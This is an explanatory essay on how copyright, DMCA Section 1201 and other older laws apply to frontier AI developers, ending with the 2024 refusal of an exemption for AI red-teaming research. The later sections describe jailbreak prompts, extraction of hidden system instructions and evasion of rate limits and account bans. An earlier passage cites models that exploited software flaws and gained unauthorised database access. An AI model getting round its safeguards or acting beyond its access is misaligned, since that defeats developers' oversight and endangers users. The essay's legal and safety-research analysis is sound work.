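# Copyright, Disclosure and Other Older Laws as Controls on Frontier AI

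## Why laws written for other purposes now govern frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that do most of this work. Because the frontier moves as models improve, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the term by what a system can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power.

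Legislatures have passed few laws aimed at frontier AI models, but many existing laws already apply to the companies that build them. Authors and publishers sue these companies for copyright infringement. Consumer regulators can order them to destroy data, securities regulators police what they tell investors, and government departments set conditions when they buy from them. A *repurposed law* is a law applied to a harm other than the one it was written to prevent.

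A novelist who sues a developer for copying her books is using copyright for its intended purpose. The law is repurposed when someone uses such a suit, or the threat of one, to slow a training run or to find out what a company knows about the risks of its model. A single case can serve both the original purpose and a new one.

### How developers make a frontier model

Older laws apply at particular points in a model's development, so the order of the steps matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages that overlap in practice.

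Developers start by gathering text, images, audio and code from across the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and sometimes take out private or copyrighted content. An item's *data provenance* is the record of where it came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms. Next comes pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and the training software adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

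Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine, mainly through reinforcement learning. This rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones, based on human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers alternate between refining and testing the model until they are satisfied with the results. Some tests measure usefulness, while others look for dangers, including attempts by red teams (people assigned to attack the model) to get around its safeguards. Test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

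A developer can then use the model internally, on its own code and research, before releasing it to the public. Outsiders know very little about this internal use. Most leading companies release a model by selling access through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model. Monitoring and updates follow release.

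A *chokepoint* is a step or input that developers cannot easily avoid, so whoever controls it can slow, price or stop the work. Pretraining is the obvious candidate because it depends heavily on data and computing power. Lim's *Polyphonic AI Regulation* finds potential chokepoints at every layer of the industry, from chips and cloud services to applications. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the data chokepoint. Researchers have refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. A restriction on training data may therefore constrain the leading companies more than the ones that follow them.

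### The harms that safety governance aims at

Most proposals for AI regulation aim to prevent a few severe harms, one of which is AI helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

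Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the February 2026 report, experts judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. By November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) could cite models that had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those incidents fall well short of loss of control, but a system would need the same skills to escape control.

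Theft of the model is the most ordinary of these dangers. A model's weights are stored as a file, so a thief who copies the file has the model. Developers often put part of their protection in the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The thief can run the model without that software, much as if the developer had released the weights openly.

Whether a developer has infringed copyright or misled investors does not determine whether its model poses any of these dangers.

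### Why the older laws arrive first

Laws written to reduce severe harm from advanced AI are few and recent. California enacted the first in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists only New York and Illinois alongside California. Worldwide, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only "a small number" of regimes had begun to turn developers' voluntary risk management into legal duties.

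Older laws have a large advantage because they are already in force. A copyright owner, for example, can sue without waiting for new legislation. A new bill must first overcome opposition from the companies it would bind. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech lobbying weakened California's bill before it passed. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and taking effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or executive action.

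Many older laws let private parties sue, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator with the staff and willingness to fight a very large company. The potential damages are also large enough to pay the lawyers. Section 504 of the US Copyright Act provides for *statutory damages*, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. These ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. To qualify, owners must usually have registered the work in time. If a training set contains 200,000 qualifying books, the ordinary minimum is $150 million.

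Lawsuits can also expose company records. In a US civil suit, each side must hand over relevant records and let the other side question its employees under oath, a stage called discovery. Judges seal some of this material, so the public gets an uneven view, but there are few alternatives. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. A lawsuit may be the only way to obtain records of a company's internal use of its own models against its wishes.

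### When a law changes purpose

*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) describes two ways in which a law's effects can change while its text stays the same. Under *drift*, circumstances change and lawmakers do not update the law. For example, Congress did not index the US minimum wage to inflation, so its value falls when prices rise unless Congress raises it. Under *conversion*, people deliberately redirect a law towards purposes beyond the original one. *Mission creep* is the gradual spread of a law to uses its makers did not intend. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids bypassing digital locks, spread this way from disc piracy to printer cartridges.

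Freeman and Spence (2014) give the fullest defence of reusing old laws in *Old Statutes, New Problems*. They argue that a polarised Congress has largely stopped updating its statutes, leaving federal agencies to apply old laws to new problems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to deal with climate change under a Clean Air Act that Congress had last amended in 1990, and energy regulators had to manage wind power under a 1935 statute. In their view, agencies move faster than Congress and know their subject, while courts and presidents keep them in check. If a court rejects an agency's new reading of a statute, Congress is unlikely to step in, so the status quo remains, with its own drawbacks.

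The evidence that agencies show restraint in applying old laws to new problems is better than one might expect. The Fish and Wildlife Service could have argued that oil and gas permits must require emissions offsets, because warming threatens the polar bear and federal law protects the bear. It chose not to because the argument was too hard to prove. However, Freeman and Spence drew their two main case studies from the fields they know best, and the agencies in both had expert staff and close White House oversight.

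Reusing an old law can also lead to a new one written for the purpose. An 1899 act barred people from dumping refuse that obstructed navigable waters, and in 1970 President Nixon used it as the basis for a water-pollution permit scheme. Herz (2015) recounts in *New Wine, Old Bottles, and a Do-Nothing Congress*, a Jotwell review of Freeman and Spence, that the scheme was never fully established but that Congress replaced it with the Clean Water Act two years later. Tobacco regulation developed similarly but more slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated cigarette makers, exposed their manipulation of nicotine levels and claimed authority to regulate them as sellers of a drug. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2000, but Congress granted the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Freeman and Spence doubt that Congress would have done so without the FDA's earlier effort.

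The main objection to reading an old statute in a new way is that it bypasses the legislature. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, explains that opponents think supporters do this because they lack the votes. Sometimes the opponents are plainly right. US broadcasting regulators once asked Congress to widen a ban on lottery broadcasts, failed, and then tried to reach prize-giveaway shows by regulation, until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1954. Freeman and Spence concede that new readings are also hard to undo, because a later Congress cannot easily start afresh once power companies have spent billions in response to a reinterpreted statute.

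Another objection is that older laws are poorly suited to AI. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* makes this case about copyright, which grew out of the printing press, and argues that strict enforcement would handicap American laboratories while Chinese ones ignored copyright. When the piece appeared, strict enforcement was still only a possibility, because federal judges in two June 2025 rulings had accepted AI training as *fair use*, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. The argument also has little force against other uses of older law, such as obtaining a company's documents.

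Wallach argues that in hard cases, judges choose between these positions by looking at the legislature. If they think Congress is functioning, they refuse to let a new reading of an old law displace it. If they think Congress is stuck, they accept the new reading as second best. He uses this to reconcile the tobacco defeat with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which states and environmental groups won a ruling that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The account fits both cases, though two cases are a narrow base. AI would be difficult for a judge who reasoned this way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The draft is some evidence that Congress is functioning, but also that it has not yet acted.

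The law has become less favorable to agencies since Freeman and Spence wrote. They relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's plan for existing power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now defer less to an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI, but this doesn't change the position of private plaintiffs, whose readings never received deference.

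Much of the case for reusing older laws assumes that agencies will enforce them, since agencies have experts, consult the public and answer to an elected president. A publisher or competitor who sues an AI company has none of those duties. Reuse still has some advantages in private lawsuits, because courts have decades of precedent on copyright and fraud, along with settled procedure and appeals. Judges can check whether the plaintiff is right about the law, but it isn't their job to ask whether the lawsuit makes anyone safer. Lim would keep antitrust, copyright, publicity rights and privacy law each to its own purpose and have regulators coordinate among them. That would limit how far these laws are stretched, but it would leave weapons and loss of control for others to address.

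### Capture, overreach and coverage gaps

Wallach opens his article with a remark by William Letwin, who wrote a history of US antitrust law, that a law never produces quite what anyone wanted: "It falls short, overshoots, or goes clean off in some other direction." The remark applies to new laws too, but a law used outside its original purpose can go wrong in more ways.

*Capture* is the use of a rule mainly to serve a particular group, such as rights holders or large AI companies, rather than the public. The Sherman Antitrust Act, Letwin's subject, is an example. Congress passed it in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that workers who organised a union were restraining trade.

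*Overreach* means applying a rule to conduct that does not cause the harm the rule targets. In 1958 Congress barred the FDA from approving any food additive that "induce[s] cancer", a ban that is still in force. Better laboratory science later showed that many popular additives carried at least a minimal risk. The FDA struggled for years with the rule, whose wording did not distinguish minimal risks from serious ones.

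A *coverage gap* is a danger that falls entirely outside a rule. Between the Supreme Court's ruling in 2000 and the new statute in 2009, the FDA could regulate the ingredients in cough drops but had no authority over the nicotine in cigarettes.

Three questions help to find these faults in any particular law: who can invoke it, what triggers it, and what it can stop. If only copyright owners can invoke it, their interests will decide which cases reach a court. The trigger is usually a copy, a broken digital lock or a false statement rather than danger, so the law is likely to cover some harmless conduct and miss some that is dangerous. An order to pay money leaves the model running, while an order to delete data or weights may not. A remedy that applies to the training data may not affect a model the company already uses internally.

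Copyright also differs from safety regulation in who can waive it. A safety inspector who finds a cracked boiler cannot sell its owner permission to keep running it, but a copyright owner can settle a suit against an AI developer for a licence fee. People who hoped the suit would halt the training run have no say in that decision.

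## How Section 1201 spread from disc piracy to printers and garage doors

Congress passed Section 1201 in October 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. By early 2003, with the relevant wording unchanged, a printer manufacturer was using it to keep a rival's toner chips off the market, and a garage-door company was using it against the maker of a universal remote control.

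### What Section 1201 forbids

Copyright traditionally governs what people do with a work, such as copying it, selling copies or performing it in public. Section 1201 governs access to the work itself, a focus that Duke Law's casebook chapter *Anti-Circumvention* treats as new to copyright law. An *access control* is a technical measure, such as encryption or a password, that limits who can reach a work. *Circumvention* means bypassing, removing or disabling such a measure without the copyright owner's authority.

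Subsection (a)(1) forbids circumventing an access control. Subsection (a)(2) forbids making, importing, selling or otherwise supplying tools for doing so. Subsection (b)(1) similarly bans tools that defeat copy controls, which are locks that let people reach a work but stop them from copying it or using it in some other way reserved to the owner. For instance, a code that lets an American DVD player show a French disc defeats an access control, while a program that lets the buyer of an e-book copy it defeats a copy control. Congress did not forbid the act of breaking a copy control, because anyone who breaks one to make an illegal copy already infringes copyright.

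A tool is illegal if its maker designed or produced it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention.

The bans on access tools and on the act of circumvention apply only to a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under Congress's loose definition, a measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. The measure does not have to be strong, and courts have rejected the defence that a cipher was too weak to count. The definition also covers measures that control access to works nobody would want to copy.

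Congress wrote seven exceptions into the section, most of them narrow. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a nonprofit library may break a lock only to decide whether to acquire the work, and only if it cannot reasonably get an identical copy in another form. A researcher studying encryption must have obtained the copy lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. A security tester needs authorisation from the computer's owner or operator. The exception most useful to competitors covers reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works. It allows circumvention where necessary to make an independently created program work with other programs. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years, but only from the ban on circumvention itself, not from the bans on tools.

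Anyone "injured by a violation" may sue, so the plaintiff need not own the copyright. A judge can issue an injunction, impound devices and eventually order their destruction. A successful plaintiff can choose either actual losses plus the violator's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device or service. A company that sold 10,000 forbidden chips would face between $2 million and $25 million in statutory damages. A judge can triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, or reduce it if the violator had no reason to know the conduct was illegal.

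Criminal penalties apply only to someone who violates Section 1201 wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. The maximum is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison for a first offence, and double that for later ones.

### What Congress wanted

The law's immediate origin was a copyright treaty that members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted in 1996. The treaty requires countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against breaking the technical measures that authors use in exercising their rights. It does not specifically require a ban on tools for breaking those measures, and it ties the measures to authors' rights more closely than subsection (a) does.

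Members of Congress were worried about copying. A Senate committee wrote of "massive piracy" because anyone could now copy a digital work and send it around the world almost instantly. Its House counterpart expected publishers to encrypt their works and sell access to them, and other people to profit by cracking the encryption or selling the means to crack it. If the law protected that encryption, copyright owners would be more willing to put their work online. Congress also required manufacturers of VHS recorders to build in a particular anti-copying technology.

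Congress also considered competition. Representative Bliley told the House in October 1998 that the interoperability exception would protect the benefits consumers got from electronic devices that worked together. The judges who later decided the printer case searched the legislative record for any sign that Congress wanted to protect locks on consumer goods and found none.

### DVDs, a conference paper and an e-book program

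The first major case was close to what Congress had in mind. Film studios encrypted their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and licensed the decryption keys to DVD player makers that agreed to keep the keys secret and limit copying. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a program that turned an encrypted film into an ordinary file. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on his website that November.

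Eight studios sued. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), named after another defendant, a federal judge in New York barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that carried it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the order in November 2001. The judges accepted that computer code is a form of speech but held that Congress could regulate what the code does. They also rejected the argument that fair use excuses circumvention, reasoning that someone who wants a clip for a lesson or a review can film the screen.

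Piracy was a real risk, because DeCSS produced near-perfect copies. But the evidence suggested that Johansen wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system for which nobody then sold a licensed player. The licensing scheme let the studios control who could make DVD players as well as copying, and Section 1201 backed both.

In 2000 a music-industry consortium, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to try to remove its digital watermarks, hidden signals that identify a recording. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, succeeded and wrote a paper about it. In April 2001 the consortium warned the team in a letter that it could face legal action under the DMCA if it published, and the researchers withdrew the paper from a conference in Pittsburgh. They sued for a ruling that they could publish. The industry replied that it had never intended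 to sue, the team presented its work that August, and a judge dismissed the case in November because no dispute remained.

Felten's research appeared to fall outside the encryption exception, because Congress had limited that exception to "the scrambling and descrambling of information" and a watermark does not scramble anything. The letter delayed publication for about four months, and no judge ruled on whether the threat had legal merit.

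The criminal provisions got their first major test that summer. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, worked for ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sold software for removing the restrictions on Adobe's e-books. Adobe complained to the FBI, whose agents arrested Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001 after he spoke at a hacker conference. After protests, Adobe withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week, but the government continued the case. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. In 2002 the trial judge rejected ElcomSoft's constitutional challenge to the law, but a jury acquitted the company that December. Prosecutors had to prove that the violation was wilful, which a civil plaintiff would not have had to do, and ElcomSoft maintained that it had believed its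 product was legal.

### When a lock on software becomes a lock on a product

US law treats the programs inside toner cartridges and garage-door openers as literary works, so copyright covers them. It does not cover the cartridges or the openers' working parts. A manufacturer can still use Section 1201 against its rivals by installing a program in its product that runs only after an exchange of signals with an approved part. A rival that wants to sell a compatible part must imitate the signal. Read literally, the law then treats the rival's part as a tool for bypassing an access control, even if the rival has copied nothing. The lock officially protects the program, although customers want a working printer and have no interest in the program itself.

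Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to business customers who agreed to use each one once and return it empty. It enforced the agreement with a chip on the cartridge. Whenever someone turned on the printer or closed its door, the chip and the printer each calculated a code, and the printer would not work unless the two matched. Static Control Components, a North Carolina company, sold a chip that produced the matching code to businesses that refilled used Lexmark cartridges and sold them cheaply.

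Lexmark sued on December 30, 2002. It claimed that the matching codes controlled access to two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and one that estimated how much toner was left. The toner program was 37 bytes in some models and 55 in others.

The trial judge in Kentucky looked up "access" in a dictionary and found that it could mean the ability to make use of something. The codes determined whether a customer could use the programs, so he concluded that the codes controlled access to the programs. On February 27, 2003, he issued a preliminary injunction that barred Static Control from making or selling the chips while the case went on (Samson, *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*).

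On October 26, 2004, the Sixth Circuit threw out the injunction in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* Judge Sutton reasoned that customers got access to the main program by buying the printer. Lexmark had not encrypted it, so any owner could read the code from the printer's memory. He compared Lexmark's codes to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. He also distinguished software that produces a film or a game, which people might pirate, from software that moves paper through a machine. The court also found that, on the evidence so far, the tiny toner program did not qualify for copyright.

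All three judges agreed that Congress had not meant to give manufacturers a monopoly over parts for products people already owned. But Sutton's argument about access depended partly on Lexmark's failure to encrypt its code, and Judge Merritt wrote separately to warn that the next manufacturer could encrypt its own. He imagined carmakers using lock-out chips to control the whole market for replacement parts. He wanted to require the plaintiff to prove that the defendant intended piracy. Otherwise, he argued, a large company could wear down a smaller rival through the cost of defending a case.

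The garage-door dispute ran at about the same time. Chamberlain sold openers with a "rolling code", which changed the radio signal after each use so that a thief could not record and replay it. Skylink made a universal remote that could operate these openers without a rolling code. Chamberlain claimed that the remote bypassed an access control on the software in its openers. A federal judge in Illinois ruled for Skylink (Gelman, 2003, *District Judge Rules that Replacement Transmitter for Garage Door Openers Does Not Violate DMCA*). Chamberlain appealed and lost on August 31, 2004.

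Chamberlain denied that it was trying to limit consumers' choices. Mark Tone, an executive at the company, complained in Door & Access Systems' *Chamberlain Appeals Landmark Technology Ruling* that Skylink's remote "tricks" the opener into behaving as if it were a less secure model. The worry about burglary was reasonable, but nobody was going to pirate the software in a garage-door opener, and a homeowner who accepted a less secure remote was taking a risk with her own garage.

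### Whether circumvention must be connected to infringement

Chamberlain's appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, because the company had also sued over patents. The judges went further than the Sixth Circuit did two months later. They required an *infringement nexus*, a connection between the Section 1201 violation and copyright infringement, so a plaintiff had to show that the defendant's product allowed access that infringed copyright or made infringement easier. In a passage quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2004), they limited the law to "forms of access that bear a reasonable relationship to the protections" of copyright. They called the consequences of ignoring this connection "both absurd and disastrous", because any manufacturer could add one copyrighted sentence or bit of software to a product, protect it with trivial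 encryption and prevent customers from using competing products with the original.

The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California and Washington, rejected the requirement of a link to copyright infringement in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a bot that played the online game *World of Warcraft* while its user was away. The game's publisher, Blizzard, banned bots and ran a program called Warden to detect them, which Glider evaded. The court found that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, so MDY was not liable for helping them infringe. It still held that MDY had violated Section 1201(a)(2), because Warden controlled access to the changing sights and sounds of the live game. Blizzard thus succeeded in using Section 1201 to enforce its ban on bots.

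The wording favours the Ninth Circuit. Subsection (b) protects "a right of a copyright owner", and infringement means violating such a right. Subsection (a) protects access to "a work", and its examples of circumvention, such as decrypting an encrypted work, need not infringe anything. The three-yearly exemptions also support the Ninth Circuit's reading. Congress created them for people whose "noninfringing uses" the ban obstructs, and those people would hardly need exemptions if circumvention without infringement were already legal.

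The Federal Circuit has the better account of what Congress was trying to do. It could also point to subsection (c), where Congress left fair use intact, since a right to fair use is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to access the work. But the Federal Circuit doesn't usually decide copyright questions for the rest of the country, and its ruling does not bind judges in California.

The requirement of a nexus to infringement matters most to people who break a lock for a lawful purpose. Suppose a researcher decrypts a program she has bought to look for security flaws, and copies nothing illegally. She has probably not violated Section 1201 under the Federal Circuit's reading, but she has under the Ninth Circuit's unless an exception or exemption covers her. A company that sells her the decryption software is in a worse position, because the temporary exemptions do not apply to tools.

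Lexmark would not necessarily have won under the Ninth Circuit's reading. The court followed the printer ruling on one point, holding that Warden did not control access to game code that players could already read on their own hard drives. So even where no nexus is required, a manufacturer that leaves its code readable may lose. One that encrypts its code has a much stronger case, which is the change of facts that Merritt had predicted.

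### How far the courts corrected the spread

Lexmark's injunction lasted almost twenty months, so one trial judge's reading of the word "access" kept a product off the market until a higher court could hear the case. Lexmark had obtained the injunction within two months of suing, partly because courts then presumed that a copyright plaintiff who was likely to win would suffer irreparable harm, and the appeals judges saw no reason to treat Section 1201 differently. The Supreme Court undermined that presumption in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), so a similar plaintiff would now probably need more evidence of harm.

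The dispute continued after the injunction, with Static Control bringing its own claims against Lexmark for unfair competition. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Static Control Components, Inc v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* summarises another appeal in August 2012. In 2014, more than eleven years after Lexmark sued, the Supreme Court let Static Control pursue a claim that Lexmark had falsely told cartridge refillers that Static Control's chips were illegal. Skylink had a far easier time, winning at the first ruling and again on appeal.

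The rulings on toner chips and garage door remotes did not change the statute. The order against Corley stood, and nobody compensated Felten's team for the delay or Sklyarov for the five months he had to stay in the United States. The Ninth Circuit, where much of the software industry is based, refused to require a connection to infringement, so the argument that failed for Chamberlain remains available there.

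It is harder to establish how common such uses of Section 1201 are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected cases like these in *Unintended Consequences*, a report it updated for more than a decade. EFF was also an advocate in several of the disputes, representing Felten and filing a brief in support of Static Control. The report is good evidence that particular kinds of misuse occurred, but EFF chose cases to show harm rather than sampling all uses of the law, so the report cannot show what share of them were abusive. Court records cannot settle the question either. Felten's case left a record only because he sued, and a researcher or small company that gave in to a threatening letter would usually leave none.

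Rights holders answer that the locks made digital markets possible. The studios did not release films digitally until they had CSS, and DVDs then quickly became an important source of revenue. This is stronger evidence for encryption than for Section 1201, because the studios began selling DVDs in 1997, the year before Congress passed the law. DeCSS was all over the internet within months of its release, and the order against Corley did not change that. The law was more effective against businesses. In 2004 a federal judge in California ruled against 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, and the company closed that year. Keeping such products out of shops may well have protected DVD sales, since most buyers would not have looked for a decryption program.

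The Copyright Office has largely sided with the rights holders. Regan A. Smith, the Office's general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Regan A. Smith* (2020) that the section had mostly worked as Congress envisioned. *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201* (2017) announced the first comprehensive public study of the provision since its enactment. In the study, the Office favoured some new permanent exemptions, including one for repair, but kept the basic structure of the law. It declined to recommend an infringement nexus because, in its view, Congress had meant the ban on circumventing access controls to stand apart from infringement. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had campaigned for reform, welcomed some of the proposals but complained that the Office "mostly leaves the law in place".

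## How exemptions to Section 1201 are granted, and why AI safety researchers were refused one

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, grants exemptions from Section 1201's ban on circumvention. Researchers who test AI systems for bias and harmful output asked for an exemption in the round that ended in October 2024. The Librarian refused, mainly because the Copyright Office had concluded that Section 1201 probably did not forbid what they were doing.

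### How the three-yearly rulemaking works

The procedure came out of the House Commerce Committee, which worried in 1998 that a flat ban would undermine fair use. Anyone may petition for an exemption. The Copyright Office then takes three rounds of written comments, first from supporters, then from opponents, then from supporters in reply, and holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the Office, must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The Register then sends a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. The 2024 round took more than sixteen months.

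Supporters of an exemption carry the burden of proof. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation for that round, sets out what they must show. The proposal must involve at least some copyrighted works, and the intended use must be likely, not just possibly, lawful. The Office will not break new ground on fair use. Supporters must also show that the ban on circumvention, rather than the market or some other obstacle, causes their difficulty. The harm must be substantial, and either already happening or likely within three years. The Register weighs the effects on research, teaching and criticism against the effect on the market for the works.

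An exemption lasts three years and lapses unless someone asks for it again. In 2021 the Librarian let players with physical disabilities bypass locks on video games to use alternative controllers. Nobody petitioned to renew that exemption, so it was the only one of that round's 26 that the Register did not recommend keeping. NTIA suggested that the Office contact the people who rely on an exemption before letting it expire. A streamlined procedure introduced in 2018 has made renewal fairly easy for the other exemptions.

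The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen. They let people unlock phones, repair tractors, use other companies' material in 3D printers and take clips from films for teaching. One new exemption covers the repair of commercial kitchen equipment, including soft-serve ice cream machines. The growth is some evidence that the process works, but it also reflects how much ordinary conduct the ban covers now that so many products contain software. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), a letter to the Register, describes the records of these proceedings as full of access controls used for purposes unrelated to copyright.

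Exemptions do not lift the bans on tools. A farmer may break the lock on her own tractor, but a company that sells her the software to do it can still be sued. Most people cannot write such software, so NTIA warned that an exemption without outside help could be worthless in practice. The Office has responded by removing from some exemptions the wording that required owners to do the work themselves. It has not said whether a repairer who breaks the lock for a customer is providing an illegal service. The Librarian also cannot excuse anyone from a contract or another law, and this limit mattered a great deal for AI research.

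### What the AI researchers asked for

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, supported him. So did the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such testers, and a group of academics from institutions including MIT, Princeton and Stanford. These supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research on any AI system, which covered discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. One study in the record had tested whether chatbots would help with thirteen forbidden activities, including writing malware and causing physical harm.

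Researchers already had an exemption for good-faith security research, which covers the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability". They feared that a judge would not apply those words to a chatbot that discriminated against some housing applicants. The Justice Department's computer-crime section also wrote that the exemption might be too narrow, and that independent red-teaming would probably be essential to the safety of AI systems.

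At the hearing on April 17, 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council gave the example of a researcher who opens an account with an AI service and writes prompts to test whether the system discriminates. The company notices and suspends the account. She then opens another with a new email address, a new credit card and a different internet address, although the terms of service allow only one account per person. Geiger argued that the suspension was an access control and the new account circumvented it.

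Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, told the same hearing that many researchers were afraid of liability for this sort of work, and pointed to an open letter that 350 researchers had signed. In a filing that August, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the number of signatures as evidence of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The letter is good evidence that researchers were worried, but weaker evidence that Section 1201 was what worried them, because the signatories feared several things, including losing their accounts.

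### What the opponents said

The formal opposition came from the entertainment and software industries. No frontier AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. Two bodies that license the encryption used on DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players, so an exemption for research on AI systems might let people break that encryption and pirate films.

Steven Englund spoke for the Joint Creators, a coalition of film, music, video-game and news trade groups. According to the transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), he said that streaming services, games and fraud-detection systems all use AI, so the proposal reached far beyond the examples its supporters had given. He also said that limits on accounts and usage let a service ration scarce capacity. His coalition argued in writing that the researchers had not identified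 any access control they needed to break, and that account agreements were the real obstacle.

David Taylor, a lawyer for the DVD licensing body, made a similar point. He said the only way he knew to circumvent a password system was brute force, or guessing passwords until one works, and nobody had proposed to do that. Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, asked whether researchers wanted to stop companies from blocking unknown testers, who look the same as malicious hackers. Geiger replied that they did not, and that companies could still suspend accounts because the exemption would only remove liability under Section 1201.

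Geiger's answer was correct, but it exposed a weakness in the request. Even with the exemption, a suspended researcher would still be locked out.

### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register at the time, first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host on their own servers and offer online, because nearly all the evidence concerned those. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful, and found that if it involved copying at all, all four fair-use factors favoured the researchers. She refused the exemption because, in her view, the obstacle to the research was the companies' control of their own platforms rather than Section 1201. The supporters had described three kinds of access control, and she rejected all of them.

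On accounts, she followed the majority of federal trial courts, which had held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person obtained them by deception. Hacking the login system would be circumvention. Researchers who opened a second account were breaking a contract, which Section 1201 does not cover.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers said they got round them by programming their software to wait longer after each refusal. Perlmutter regarded that as complying with the limits, and OpenAI's documentation recommended it. Researchers had also mentioned sending requests from changing internet addresses. She doubted that this was circumvention either, citing a case in which a website had blocked some sources of traffic while leaving others open.

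The supporters' best argument concerned the safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful output. Developers filter what users type and what the model produces, add hidden instructions to each conversation, and train the model to refuse. A researcher can often defeat all of these safeguards with a jailbreak prompt, a message worded to draw out the forbidden answer, for example by wrapping the question in a role-play. Perlmutter reasoned that an access control must require the user to supply something, such as a password, to get in. The safeguards require nothing of the kind, and an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts pass through them. A jailbreak prompt is processed like any other message, so it does not disable the safeguard the way decryption disables a lock.

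NTIA agreed with Perlmutter that getting around account restrictions and rate limits is not circumvention. Otherwise, it noted, anyone who opened a new account after being suspended from an online service might be breaking federal law. But it disagreed with her about jailbreaks. A developer may train its model to keep its hidden instructions secret, and those instructions may themselves be a copyrighted work. A prompt that extracts them would then give the researcher access to a work the developer had protected. NTIA thought that at least some jailbreaks of this kind were circumvention and that the researchers should therefore get their exemption. Perlmutter answered only that the jailbreaks described in the record were unlikely to qualify. NTIA has the stronger argument on this narrow point, since the statute covers measures that control access to any copyrighted work, but most safety testing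 seeks a harmful answer rather than the developer's instructions.

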